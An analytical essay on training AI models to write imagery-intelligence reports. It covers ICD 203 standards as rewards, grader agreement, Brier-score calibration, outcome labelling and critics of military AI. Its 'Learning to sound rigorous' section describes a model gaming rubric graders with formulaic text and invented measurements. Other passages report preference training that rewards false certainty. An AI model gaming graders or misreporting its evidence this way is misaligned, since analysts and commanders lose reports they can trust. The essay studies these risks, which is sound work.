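Standard 1 requires analysts to describe what affects a source's quality. The directive's examples include completeness, age, technical elements of collection, and "possible denial and deception". All of these matter in the clearing. An image taken at dawn supports a claim only about dawn, because the vehicles may have left by noon. The netting is an attempt at denial, and someone expecting a satellite might put decoys under it. Much imagery now comes from companies, and ExecutiveGov, a news site, reports that a newer companion standard covers how agencies cite commercial information, including AI-backed services.

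Standard 2 requires analysts to express uncertainty and explain where it comes from. For likelihood they must use one of two sets of words, each tied to the same seven ranges:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
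| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Report B's "likely (65%)" fits the scale. The figure is useful, because "likely" alone would cover anything from 55% to 80%.

Analysts may state a confidence level, but never in the same sentence as a likelihood. "We assess with moderate confidence that the vehicles are likely launchers" breaks this rule because a reader could think "moderate" lowers the likelihood further. The analyst has to write that the vehicles are likely launchers, then say in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgement is moderate because it is based on one image.

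Under standard 3, analysts must distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgements, and must state any assumption their argument depends on. For example, they might assume that all six vehicles in the clearing are the same type, so that a clue about one applies to the rest. Standard 4 requires them to consider plausible alternatives, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious effects. Transporters are an obvious alternative here. Decoys are less likely, but the possibility would matter a good deal to a commander about to fire missiles at them.

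Under Standard 8, analysts must make the most accurate judgements possible on the information available and "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being ...". An analyst who reported only "vehicles of unknown type" could never be wrong about launchers, but would fall short of this standard if the evidence supported a more specific judgement.

The other four standards cover relevance to the reader (5), a clear and logical argument with the main message first (6), consistency with earlier reports or an explanation of any change (7), and useful visuals (9). ODNI also requires analysts to adapt all nine to a product's purpose and deadline, and lets agencies add standards for their own missions. NGA could therefore write a supplement for imagery, or a shorter one for live video, without waiting for a new directive.

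### From a rule to a reward

Training a model on a directive's standards requires turning them into numerical scores, starting with a scoring guide that describes poor and excellent work under each standard. ODNI already has such a guide for human evaluators. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes a 26-page document, not publicly available, that evaluators use to rate a report as poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3) on each standard. Two raters agree on the ratings and a third checks them.

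Next, a grader applies the guide to a model's drafts. As with preference votes, people cannot mark every draft, so developers would probably need to automate the marking. They could give a language model the guide and have it mark drafts directly, or train a separate model to predict the marks people would give. Stray (2023), in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, proposes the second method for systems that choose which reports an analyst sees. Evaluators would mark a sample of the output, perhaps on ODNI's scale, and a model would predict their marks for the rest, much as YouTube and Facebook predict users' survey answers. Stray has not tested the proposal, and he warns that skilled raters' time is expensive and the resulting data sparse.

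The marks then have to become a single reward. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Here $s_k(x,y)$ is the mark that report $y$ on image $x$ gets for standard $k$, and $w_k$ is that standard's weight. This total replaces the reward learned from preference pairs, and the rest of the training can stay the same, including the β penalty. Unlike a preference pair, the marks show a developer why one report ranked above another.

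Similar scoring guides already exist for reports that combine text and pictures. *MIRA* (2026), a paper on a report-writing agent for civilian research topics, generates each request together with a hidden list of subquestions. Each subquestion specifies any visual evidence its answer needs, and at least one must need some. A list like this for the clearing might require evidence of the vehicles' length, their tracks and what stood there last month.

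### Grading the two reports

The marks below are illustrative. They follow the wording of the directive, because ODNI's detailed guide is not public.

| Standard | Report A: "Six missile launchers have deployed." | Report B: "The six covered vehicles are likely (65%) launchers; heavy transporters cannot be excluded." |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | 0: no sensor, date or viewing conditions | 1: "covered" hints at the image's limits |
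| 2. Uncertainty | 0: none expressed | 1: gives a likelihood without reasons or confidence |
| 3. Information and judgement | 0: presents inference as fact | 2: separates them but omits assumptions |
| 4. Alternatives | 0: none | 1: names transporters without a likelihood, omits decoys |
| 5. Relevance | 1: plain subject, no implications | 1: plain subject, no implications |
| 6. Argument | 1: clear message, no support | 1: clear message, no support |
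| 7. Change | 0: no mention of earlier images | 0: no mention of earlier images |
| 8. Accuracy | Unconditioned | Unconditioned |
| 9. Visuals | 0: no annotated image | 0: no annotated image |

Report A earns 2 marks out of 24 and Report B earns 7, excluding standard 8, which has no numbers on ODNI's scale. Suppose a developer uses each report's score divided by 24 as the reward, sets β to 0.1 and starts from a model that writes the two reports equally often. The trained model would then choose Report B about 89% of the time, even if 70 analysts in 100 preferred Report A.

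That result depends on adding the marks. As van Gelder points out, addition makes every standard optional, so a report with terrible logic can still score well by meeting the other standards. Multiplying the marks prevents this, but both reports have a zero on at least one standard, so both products are zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Weighting the marks raises a different problem, because somebody has to decide how much an annotated image should count relative to a sound argument, and the answer may differ between a warning and a long-term study.

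The marks for accuracy, standard 8, look strangest. On ODNI's scale, raters grade it "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", depending on how firmly a report commits to a judgement. Report A commits completely, so it would probably get the top grade, and it would keep that grade even if the vehicles turned out to be transporters. Raters who mark a report on the day it goes out can hardly grade whether its judgement is correct, since they don't know what is under the netting either.

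Both reports leave plenty of room for improvement. A model trained this way might eventually write Report C:

"One optical image from 06:10 shows six long vehicles under netting in a clearing that was empty last month. They are likely (65%) launchers, because their length and spacing match those of a known launcher unit. Confidence is low because the judgement rests on one image and on the assumption that all six vehicles are the same type. Heavy transporters are the main alternative (30%), and decoys are possible (5%)."

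Many officers would prefer Report C to the other two, provided they have time to read it and the model actually measured the spacing.

### Attempts to apply the standards to machines

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) turned the nine standards into a checklist for software. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) includes among its examples a tool that links analysts' chat messages to moving objects in surveillance video, a task close to imagery intelligence. Blasch and colleagues gave the tool 3 for sources and for accuracy but 0 for alternatives, which they judged acceptable because real-time reporting leaves little time for options. They gave another tool the top mark for alternatives because it "provides top 20 assessments", but a list of twenty guesses could be padding, and the scorecard doesn't show whether it is. They assigned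 all the scores themselves, as notional values.

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested MAST with people who do related work. They built two versions of each of two tools, one designed to score high on MAST and one designed to score low. The low versions worked more like black boxes, giving users less information about the tool and its evidence.

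The first tool compared two photographs of faces and recommended whether they showed the same person. The researchers had 146 US airport security officers use it on 80 pairs. Officers with the high version rated it better on all nine standards and trusted it more on one of two questionnaires. They were right 77% of the time, compared with 75% for the other group, but that difference could be due to chance. They also took about two seconds longer on each decision.

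The second tool summarised documents. With its help, 23 analysts from the Department of Homeland Security investigated a fictional terrorist threat and wrote short reports, which four researchers marked against the known answer. The 11 analysts with the high version found its messages more credible, but their reports scored 2.82 on average, against 3.33 for the 12 with the low version. This shows that a tool can gain credibility by following the standards without visibly improving its users' work, though the sample is too small to show that the high version made the reports worse.

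The users' own MAST ratings also correlated with their trust in the tool, and among the analysts they accounted for around 60% of the variation in trust. If a developer used such ratings as a reward, much of the reward would reflect users' trust in the model, and training to standards would revert to training on preferences. Neither experiment used overhead imagery or trained a model on the ratings. *PADTHAI-MM* (2024) turns the approach into a step-by-step method for designing tools, with the document summariser as its case study.

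McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, worked out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet standards 3 and 4. It would need to cite its sources so that an analyst could repeat the search, mark what it had taken directly from them, and describe facts without characterising them. His example is a surveillance report on a driver who ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. To say in a summary that the driver moved "evasively" is to make a judgement. In imagery, so is describing six long vehicles under netting as "concealed launchers". For standard 4, the tool would have to offer plausible alternatives and explain why each was weaker than the main judgement. He presents these as tests that agencies could run, and reports no results.

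IARPA, the research agency behind the Curveball statement, has a programme that uses machine feedback differently. *REASON* describes software that would comment on an analyst's draft as a grammar checker does, pointing out missed evidence and weak steps in the reasoning, but would not write the report. If it worked well, it might also serve as a grader in training, though IARPA doesn't propose that. IARPA planned nearly four years of development from 2023, with independent testing, and its public description gives no results.

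Official AI policy does not require models to meet the analytic standards themselves. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as ICD 505, requires agencies, where relevant, to design AI so that their staff can adhere to ICD 203. Staff remain accountable for the analysis and must be able to challenge or reject what the AI produces. The directive prohibits unlawful discriminatory bias in AI but leaves analytic bias to ICD 203 and its guidance. ICD 203 concerns analysts' awareness of their own assumptions and, as McMahon observes, doesn't explicitly address technology. Neither directive defines analytic bias in a model's draft or sets out how to measure it, though unpublished guidance might. McMahon would amend ICD 203 to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgement and explain their reasoning. This would clarify the analyst's duty but would not give developers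 anything to train on.

### Whether graders agree

A reward based on people's marks is only as consistent as those marks. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) appears to be the first published test of whether people agree when they apply ODNI's scale. The researchers recruited 15 people at the University of Melbourne who had humanities research training and experience of marking essays. After two hours of joint practice, each marked the same 64 reports over four working days. The reports were written answers to hypothetical intelligence problems and involved no imagery. The researchers left out standard 7 because the problems had no earlier reports to compare.

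The researchers measured agreement with the intra-class correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Raters whose marks are averaged | Agreement | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | poor |
| 2 | 0.498 | fair |
| 3 | 0.608 | good |
| 6 | 0.768 | excellent |
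| 15 | 0.897 | excellent |

With a single rater, well over half of the variation in marks came from something other than the report. A model trained on such marks would be learning noise much of the time. Averaging the marks of three raters reduces that noise considerably, and ODNI's own procedure also uses three. Averaging three copies of one machine grader would not help in the same way. The copies would probably agree closely, but they would share the same misreadings of the guide, which averaging cannot remove.

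Dropping the standard on visuals raised agreement among three raters from 0.608 to 0.759. That made sense for puzzles presented in text, but in an imagery report an arrow on the picture may be the best evidence, so a developer could not simply drop the standard there too.

The raters were new to the scale, and Marcoci and colleagues leave open whether senior evaluators would do better on real reports. Experience might make them more consistent, but real problems would be harder to mark.

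### Whether compliance makes reports more accurate

Raters can agree perfectly on the quality of a report whose conclusions are wrong. Marcoci and colleagues explicitly leave to future research whether highly rated reports reach correct conclusions. The 2018 paper by Marcoci and co-authors offers some reassurance on a narrower point. According to van Gelder's summary, marks on ODNI's scale broadly matched the judgement of members of the research team, who used a different method. But this compared two opinions of a report's quality without checking either against the facts.

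Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, are much more critical. They argue that tradecraft norms, including the structured techniques that analysts learn as a remedy for bias, spread because respected insiders endorsed them, without tests of whether they improve judgement. They also fear that constant warnings against overconfidence produce underconfidence, and cite studies that found it in intelligence analysts. A grader could easily make this worse by giving marks for visible doubt and none for being right, since a model that has good grounds for 90% then loses no marks by writing 65%. Standard 8 forbids such timidity, but a grader who doesn't know what the evidence supports will have trouble spotting it.

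The claim that compliance raises accuracy remains unproven for both text and imagery, though it may be true. Analysts who have to write down an alternative might sometimes notice that it fits better, and Curveball's story might have been discredited sooner if every report had described how little was known about him. A language model might benefit less, because its answer can already be fixed by the time it writes the paragraph on alternatives.

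### Learning to sound rigorous

Some of the Melbourne raters complained of "box-ticking". One felt that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the author had done it badly. Another noticed that a report that gave a probability with no explanation earned a "fair", while one with a wrong explanation lost marks. If raters who know about this problem still reward form, a model trained on their marks could easily learn to produce it.

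Report C shows how this could happen. Apart from the time and the number of vehicles, the model could write almost the same words about any clearing with something under a net. A grader who sees only the text would give it high marks each time, even if the model had never measured the spacing and no image from last month existed. A smaller β would make the problem worse. None of the ICD 203 research described here trained a model on rating-scale marks, so this remains a prediction based on how people grade and how optimisation works. Stray doubts that any formal metric can fully escape gaming.

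Defenders of the standards reasonably reply that the fault lies in the grading. A report with invented measurements breaks standards 1, 3 and 8, however neatly it is laid out. A grader with access to the image could count the vehicles, check the measurements and look for last month's picture. The developer could also replace the image with one of an empty clearing and see whether the launchers still appear in the report. These checks work well for observations but poorly for the 65%, which is the part a commander most needs to get right.

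Another answer is to score reports on their flaws rather than their strengths. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence organisations*, a recruitment post from a Melbourne research group, describes a "Reasoning Stress Test" in which raters search a report for specific reasoning flaws. Under such a method, a model could not raise its score by adding a paragraph on alternatives, and each extra claim would give the rater another chance to find a mistake. But the method would also push a model towards claiming as little as possible, so it would need a separate reward for useful judgements.

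The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion piece, accepts that tradecraft can turn into a performance but argues that agencies should keep it. It proposes extending the standards to AI inputs, prompts and choice of model, and building them into the tools. AI may make standard 4 easier to meet, since testing rival explanations used to take analysts a lot of time. This is a reasonable case for using the standards to shape what a model writes, and it holds even if the standards haven't made anyone more accurate.

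The standards also make errors easier to find later. According to ODNI's text, clarity lets readers assess accuracy once the necessary information arrives. "Launchers cannot be ruled out" would be consistent with almost anything found in the clearing, whereas someone can score Report B's 65% figure when the netting comes off.

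## The case for training on verified outcomes

A commander who reads that a clearing contains launchers mostly wants to know whether it does. Analysts' preferences and the tradecraft standards are both ways to judge a report before anyone has checked the clearing, so training on either can reward a report that is wrong. Supporters of outcome training would wait until someone has checked, then reward the model for being right and for expressing the right degree of confidence.

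Preference training doesn't teach a model how sure to be. *SAVOR* (2026), a paper on false descriptions by vision-language models, notes that preference pairs teach a model to rank one answer above another but never require the score it gives an answer to be numerically correct. If analysts prefer a vehicle identification given with 95% confidence to one given with 65%, because it is easier to act on, training moves the model towards 95% even when the identification is wrong. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT's computer science department, argues that false certainty is worse than a plain mistake. If a model claims to be 95% sure but is right only half the time, its users get no warning that they should check elsewhere.

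An accurate probability also separates facts from priorities, since analysts who disagree about how soon to warn the commander can still use the same 65% estimate.

### Scoring a probability

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier published a way to score forecasts, now called the Brier score. For a single statement it is

$$B = (q - a)^2$$

where $q$ is the stated probability and $a$ is 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose 100 clearings look like the one with the netted vehicles, and 65 of them contain launchers. The table shows how a model would score if it gave the same probability every time.

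| Stated probability of launchers | Score on each of the 65 with launchers | Score on each of the 35 without | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.250 |
| 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.228 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.318 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.350 |

The model that always gives 95% does slightly better on most clearings but loses heavily on the rest. If launchers are present with probability $p$, the average score is

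$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term depends only on the clearings. The second is zero when the model states the true probability and grows as the stated probability moves away from the true one in either direction. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between $q$ and $a$, the average penalty would be 0.455 for always giving 65% and only 0.35 for always giving 100%, so training would push the model towards false certainty.

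A model that gives 65% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which clearings to worry about. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, note that a model can reach zero calibration error by always stating its overall accuracy, even though its stated confidence then doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, unlike calibration error, rewards telling cases apart. Suppose another model uses the axle spacing and gives 90% for 50 clearings, 45 of which hold launchers, and 40% for the other 50, of which 20 do. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its average score is better, at 0.165 instead of 0.228.

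### Turning the score into a reward

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on correctness, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

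$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If "launchers" has a 65% chance of being right, a model that gives that answer with 65% confidence earns 0.4225 on average. With 95% confidence it earns 0.3325. If "transporters" has a 30% chance of being right, giving that answer with 30% confidence earns 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right.

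The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model could give a wrong answer, such as "six fishing boats", with 0% confidence and get a perfect score. The penalty for confident mistakes must also have a limit. A logarithmic score is proper too, but its penalty is unlimited. If it replaced the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn about −0.19 on average, while the "six fishing boats" answer would earn zero.

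The researchers trained a text model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the evidence was often incomplete. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as expected calibration error. The model trained on correctness alone answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term reduced the calibration error to 0.03, with accuracy at 62.1%. Prompting the first model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 0.34.

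The error rose to 0.21 on six unfamiliar sets of questions, where it was 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.40 before any training. The model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers could also add up to more than 100%, as if it had put launchers at 65% and transporters at 50%. For intelligence work, 0.21 is probably a better guide than 0.03, because analysts would use the model on unverified clearings, which a developer cannot train it on.

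Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the same score by a different route. Their method reads the probability $m_i$ that the model gives to each possible confidence figure from 0 to 100, and averages the Brier score over all of them:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} m_i \left(a - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Training requires a record of whether each answer was right, but nobody has to decide how confident the model should have been. Across five sets of text questions, the average calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for one model, from 0.439 to 0.188 for a second, and only from 0.378 to 0.287 for a third.

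Uneven results like these may partly reflect the habits a model starts with. Wang and colleagues found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, and that their wrong answers also clustered at high confidence. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels a model states, so a model that almost never states 30% has little chance to learn that 30% would have earned a higher reward. One model trained with the Brier reward had a success rate 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues got better results by first training models on examples spread across the whole range of confidence. An imagery model may need the same preparation before it will describe a finding as "unlikely".

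### Separating sight from reasoning

A vision-language model can misread an image, or read it correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites analyses in which such models stated high confidence in things they had made up, and were even more overconfident when the images were degraded. This is a serious fault for imagery work, where haze over a clearing should make a model less sure.

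Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train a model to describe the image and reason about it separately, and to give a confidence for each stage. The two are then combined by their harmonic mean:

$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

This average stays close to the lower figure. A model that is 90% confident it sees six long vehicles under netting, and 50% confident in the inference that they are launchers, would have an overall confidence of about 64%. Analysts following Standard 3 of ICD 203 separate information from judgement in much the same way. The separate figures would also help an analyst decide whether to get a better image, if confidence in the description is low, or consult a colleague who knows the unit, if the reasoning is in doubt.

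The final answer in these experiments had a known correct value, but the model's description of the image did not, so Xiao and colleagues built a substitute score. They hid 80% of the image at random and measured how much the model's word probabilities changed. A large change suggests the description depends on the image. They combined this with a measure of how decisively the model chose each word. They tested the score on 1,500 descriptions that another AI model had judged correct or incorrect. Given one of each, it rated the correct one higher about three times in four. The score would not catch a good decoy, because a model can depend heavily on the image, choose its words decisively and still call a dummy a launcher.

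Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual problems and tested on 13 benchmarks, mostly diagrams, maths and puzzles. Training cut a four-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its accuracy from 51.6% to 72.7%. Damani and colleagues' simpler reward brought the same model to an error of 0.167 and an accuracy of 70.4%, so most of the improvement came from adding a reward for calibration, even a simple one. For a model twice the size, the results table shows the error falling from 0.401 to 0.071, though the text gives a starting error of 0.204.

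The researchers also removed the images from one set of problems. The smaller model's average confidence fell from 83% to 22%, compared with a fall from 94% to 53% under the simpler reward. The separate visual confidence clearly helped, though 22% is still high for a question about a missing image. None of these calibration experiments used overhead imagery or intelligence analysts.

### Confidence that ignores the description

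Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether a model's confidence depends on what it has just written. They replaced the model's description of the image but kept the image, question, reasoning and answer the same. In the clearing example, this would be like replacing "six long vehicles under netting" with another description and checking whether the 65% confidence changed.

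On four maths benchmarks, the ordinary four-billion-parameter model's confidence barely changed in about 40% of these swaps, compared with 82–90% after VL-Calibration training. In another test, the model's written reasoning was hidden from it before it stated its confidence. Its confidence fell modestly as up to three-quarters of the text was hidden, but rose again when all of it was hidden. When the model wrote "wait" or "let me recheck" in its reasoning, its confidence did not consistently drop afterwards.

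In another test, Yang and colleagues planted a single error in the description, the reasoning or the answer. The error lowered the trained model's confidence by only about five percentage points, averaged over ten benchmarks, and errors in the description generally had the least effect. Yet training had cut the model's calibration error from 0.432 to 0.116 on the same benchmarks. They suggest that both can be true because a model can learn how often it tends to be right on questions of a given difficulty, and report that figure without checking its work on the current question. An imagery model could do the same by learning that about 65% of netted clearings hold launchers.

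*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods for text models, arguing that they calibrate a "reporting interface" instead of the underlying uncertainty. It proposes sampling several answers to the same question and rewarding agreement in meaning when the answers are right and disagreement when they are wrong.

The model still had the image during Yang and colleagues' swaps, so it may have drawn its confidence from the image rather than from its own description. That would fit Xiao and colleagues' finding that confidence dropped when they removed the images. It is still a problem for an analyst, who reads the description to decide whether to believe the confidence figure. If the two are largely unconnected, an analyst who finds a mistake in the vehicle count can't tell from it how far to discount the 65%. Yang and colleagues tested fairly small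 models, mostly on maths, and leave open whether larger ones behave the same way.

### Where the truth comes from

Maths problems used for training come with an answer key, but for an image of a clearing, somebody has to find out what was there. The easiest way is usually to take another image, but the sensors that could take it are also needed to find new targets. Diehl and Sloan (2005), in *Battle Damage Assessment*, an article drawn from a Pentagon programme on checking the results of strikes, describe a "continuous tug-of-war" between the two tasks. In a 2002 exercise in Korea, programme staff saw analysts rely almost entirely on imagery to judge damage, although the simulation could produce reports from more than 50 other sources. If a second analyst confirms the launchers from a second image, the label still rests on an analyst's judgement, and a decoy that fooled the first analyst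 may also fool the second.

Exercises offer cleaner labels, because friendly troops know what they put under each net. An agency could stage hundreds of clearings with launchers, transporters and dummies, and photograph them in good weather and bad. The public radar images that Ramirez and colleagues used have a similar advantage, because the vehicles in them were known. However, friendly troops hide things in their own way, so a model calibrated on their nets may be less reliable on an enemy's.

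Inspectors and captured records can settle questions that no sensor can, usually after a war. The US Strategic Bombing Survey produced an *Evaluation of photographic intelligence in the Japanese homeland*, with a separate part on camouflage, concealment and deception. But access doesn't always bring certainty. During the 1991 Gulf War, American commanders announced that aircraft had knocked out 16 mobile Scud missile launchers and 30 fixed ones. According to Time magazine, Iraq later denied losing any of them to air attack. UN inspectors had supervised the destruction of some launchers, Iraq said it had scrapped the rest, and nobody had evidence to disprove this. The Pentagon conceded that the damage was less than it had thought.

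*Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991), a US defence intelligence assessment, describes a real case similar to the clearing. Aircrews reported destroying launchers, but a review of the available imagery and gun-camera film indicated that many of these were similar-looking vehicles. Iraq used decoys and operated its launchers in areas full of other vehicles. It could also move or hide launchers that had been hit, which made damage assessment "extremely difficult". Secrecy is a further obstacle to training. The assessment is public only in redacted form, and proof of what was in a clearing may come from an intercepted call or an agent, which the people building the model may not be allowed to see.

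### The barn at Viti

Phil Haun, an American pilot, flew 28 combat missions over Kosovo in 1999. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) describes how he returned in 2010 to six of his strike sites and compared what he had reported with what local people remembered. Haun was identifying targets from the air rather than analysing imagery, but the inferences are similar.

Witnesses confirmed Haun's reports where he had seen the target itself. He was wrong about a long metal building near the village of Viti, where he had relied on indirect evidence. Intelligence had placed Serbian tanks in the area, and he could see freshly dug earth berms of the kind that protect tanks and heavy vehicle tracks leading to the building. He got permission to bomb it. The clues were all accurate, but the Serbian troops had left the day before, and the farmer and his wife were using the building as a barn again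 and had moved in their car, tractor and 60 sheep.

Haun believed for more than a decade that the strike had succeeded. After the bombs fell, he had seen pale yellowish-green smoke, the same colour other pilots had reported the day before from a building where drone footage had shown Serbian vehicles being hidden. A developer collecting outcomes in 1999 could easily have recorded the strike on the barn as a confirmed success. A calibration reward would then have trained the model to be more confident the next time it saw berms and tracks. The building's use had also changed overnight, so a correct label for one day's image would have been wrong for the next day's.

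Damage claims for Kosovo as a whole also conflicted. US military leaders first claimed that half of some 300 Serbian tanks had been destroyed. NATO cut the figure to 110 and later to 93 tanks hit, 26 of them catastrophic losses. The Serbian commander put the losses at 13. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* reports that NATO's reviewers started with 1,955 mission reports from pilots and counted a strike as successful only if at least one other source supported it. Another article in the magazine lists cockpit video, findings on site and later imagery among 15 types of supporting evidence. But the Serbs had time to tow away damaged vehicles, so an empty site could mean a miss, a decoy or a successful strike. Haun found that, of everything he attacked, they had abandoned only what he hit in the war's final days.

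### Which cases get checked

Haun's six sites were close to main roads because unexploded bombs made other areas unsafe, including those where the Serbs had put many of their decoys. He calls the evidence anecdotal and biased. Any set of verified outcomes will have some bias of this kind, because people choose what to check.

Suppose analysts check an identification only when they doubt it. Of 100 similar clearings identified as launcher sites, 65 hold launchers. The analysts doubt 20 of the 100, perhaps because another source places the missile unit elsewhere, and find launchers at only 8 of those 20. If the developer trains on the checked cases, the reward pushes the model's estimated chance of a launcher towards 40%, although the right figure for all 100 is 65%. The model can't correct for this when the reason for the doubt isn't in the image. If analysts instead checked only bombed sites,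 the data would contain few of the launchers that everyone had missed.

Rare events make training harder even when outcomes are checked fairly. If one clearing in 1,000 holds a launcher, a model that always gives 0% has a Brier score of 0.001, which looks excellent even though the model has missed every launcher. A developer can give rare cases more weight in training, but must then correct the model's probabilities, and may have only a handful of real examples.

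Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether a model is calibrated. If a model correctly gives each of 20 verified clearings a 65% chance of containing launchers, 13 would contain them on average, but anything from 9 to 17 would be unremarkable. An agency could need years to collect enough cases of one vehicle type in one region, and the enemy may have changed its methods by then. In Haun's experience, the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days.

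### Questions without an answer key

The number of vehicles, their type and whether they later moved can all be scored in principle. Their purpose is harder to score, because the launchers' commander might not have decided it yet, and even a captured order would show only what somebody was told to do.

Warnings can also prevent the events they predict. If an analyst reports that the launchers are likely to fire tonight, and the commander moves aircraft overhead, the crews may stay under their nets. The prediction then counts as false, even if it was correct when the analyst made it. Judgements about causes are also hard to verify. The 1991 assessment found that Iraq launched fewer missiles than in its earlier war with Iran. It gave air attacks as a possible contributing cause, but did not present the figures as conclusive because Iraq's aims in the two wars were different.

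Developers can replace some of these questions with ones that have verifiable answers, such as whether the launchers will leave the clearing within 48 hours or whether the crews will raise a missile by Friday. A model might become very good at forecasting both. But a launcher can leave a clearing to fire, to hide or to go in for repair, so a correct forecast of its movement does not answer the commander's question about intent.

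## The case for leaving judgement to analysts

An armed force could avoid the problem of scoring intent by never asking a model about it. Machines would find and track objects and changes, and analysts would decide what these mean. The proposal comes from imagery intelligence but has been tested in radiology.

### Machine-first detection

Pierson wants automated detection to become the standard first pass over imagery. Analysts would scan by hand only where a case demands it, and would have to justify doing so. She considers machines ready for change detection, which picks out departures from a known baseline across wide areas, and for persistent object monitoring, which follows vehicles, ships and launchers over time. Analysts would then spend their effort on "meaning, intent, and consequence". Under this division, a vision-language model could describe the clearing but could not write "have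 deployed".

Pierson blames institutions more than technology for the slow progress. Agencies train and reward analysts for their own judgement, so analysts gain little by supervising a machine. Classification rules keep developers away from the images they need for retraining. Acquisition rules freeze a model once it is approved, while adversaries keep changing their camouflage. Agencies also have little doctrine on how a finished report should reflect a detector's confidence score, so they fall back on manual review. She would give every computer vision project an operational sponsor, criteria for moving into regular use and a termination date.

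Her diagnosis is plausible, but she cites no error rates for detectors or analysts, so it is hard to tell how much of the reluctance is habit rather than sound caution. She also concedes that targeting needs finely graded labels, which are hard to keep current when an enemy modifies its equipment and uses deception, and that problem is at least partly technical. Some analysts seem willing to accept machine help. Air University's *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* quotes Kalweit, who managed imagery analysts, as saying that they felt positive about it, "especially for monitoring the mundane". NGA has also asked industry for tools to reduce manual analysis, as Bordoloi (2026) reported in *NGA Seeks AI-Driven Solutions for Automated Global Change Detection*.

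### Keeping models out of targeting

Some organisations would allow far less military use of AI than Pierson would. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which Amnesty International and more than 130 other organisations signed, calls on states to stop using AI tools, including large language models, in military targeting. It also asks companies not to sell multimodal models for military decision-making, even for non-lethal purposes, until genuine accountability and human control are possible. The signatories reject a "human in the loop" as a remedy, because a person who approves a machine's suggestions at speed may do so without scrutinising them.

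Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet conditions such as meaningful human control. If commanders cannot see how unreliable an inference is, it argues, they apply the law to a "representation of the situation" that they cannot test. In the case of the clearing, the six boxes marked "launcher" are such a representation. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, the disarmament group Article 36 also wants states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until international rules exist.

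Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects specifically to generative models. Khlaaf argues that they fabricate outputs, are often around 50% accurate, and perform poorly in situations unlike their training data. That figure is too general to show how well a model would do on a given kind of image, since accuracy in the experiments on civilian overhead imagery varied widely with the task. Khlaaf also argues that a model too unreliable for an autonomous weapon is too unreliable to advise a person, because automation bias makes the person a weak check on the model. This holds only if people catch few of the model's mistakes, which experiments would need to test.

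Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) also warn in *Mind the Gap* that commercial foundation models, the large general models that agencies adapt, give adversaries more ways to attack military systems, and that armed forces may need to keep their systems separate from these models. An agency could address this risk by training its own model, at much greater cost, but the other critics' objections would remain.

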